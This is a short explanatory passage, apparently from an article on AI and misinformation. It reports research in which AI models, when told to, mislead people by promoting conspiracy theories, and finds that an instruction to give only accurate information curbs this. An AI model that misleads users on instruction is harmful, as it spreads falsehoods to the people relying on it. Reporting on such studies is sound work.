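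All these remedies require effort from the user, but changing the model can also help. When Costello and colleagues told a model to give only accurate information, it became far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them in the first place. This works when a model would otherwise mislead people because it was told to. A model that is mistaken could follow the accuracy instruction and still give the wrong answer.
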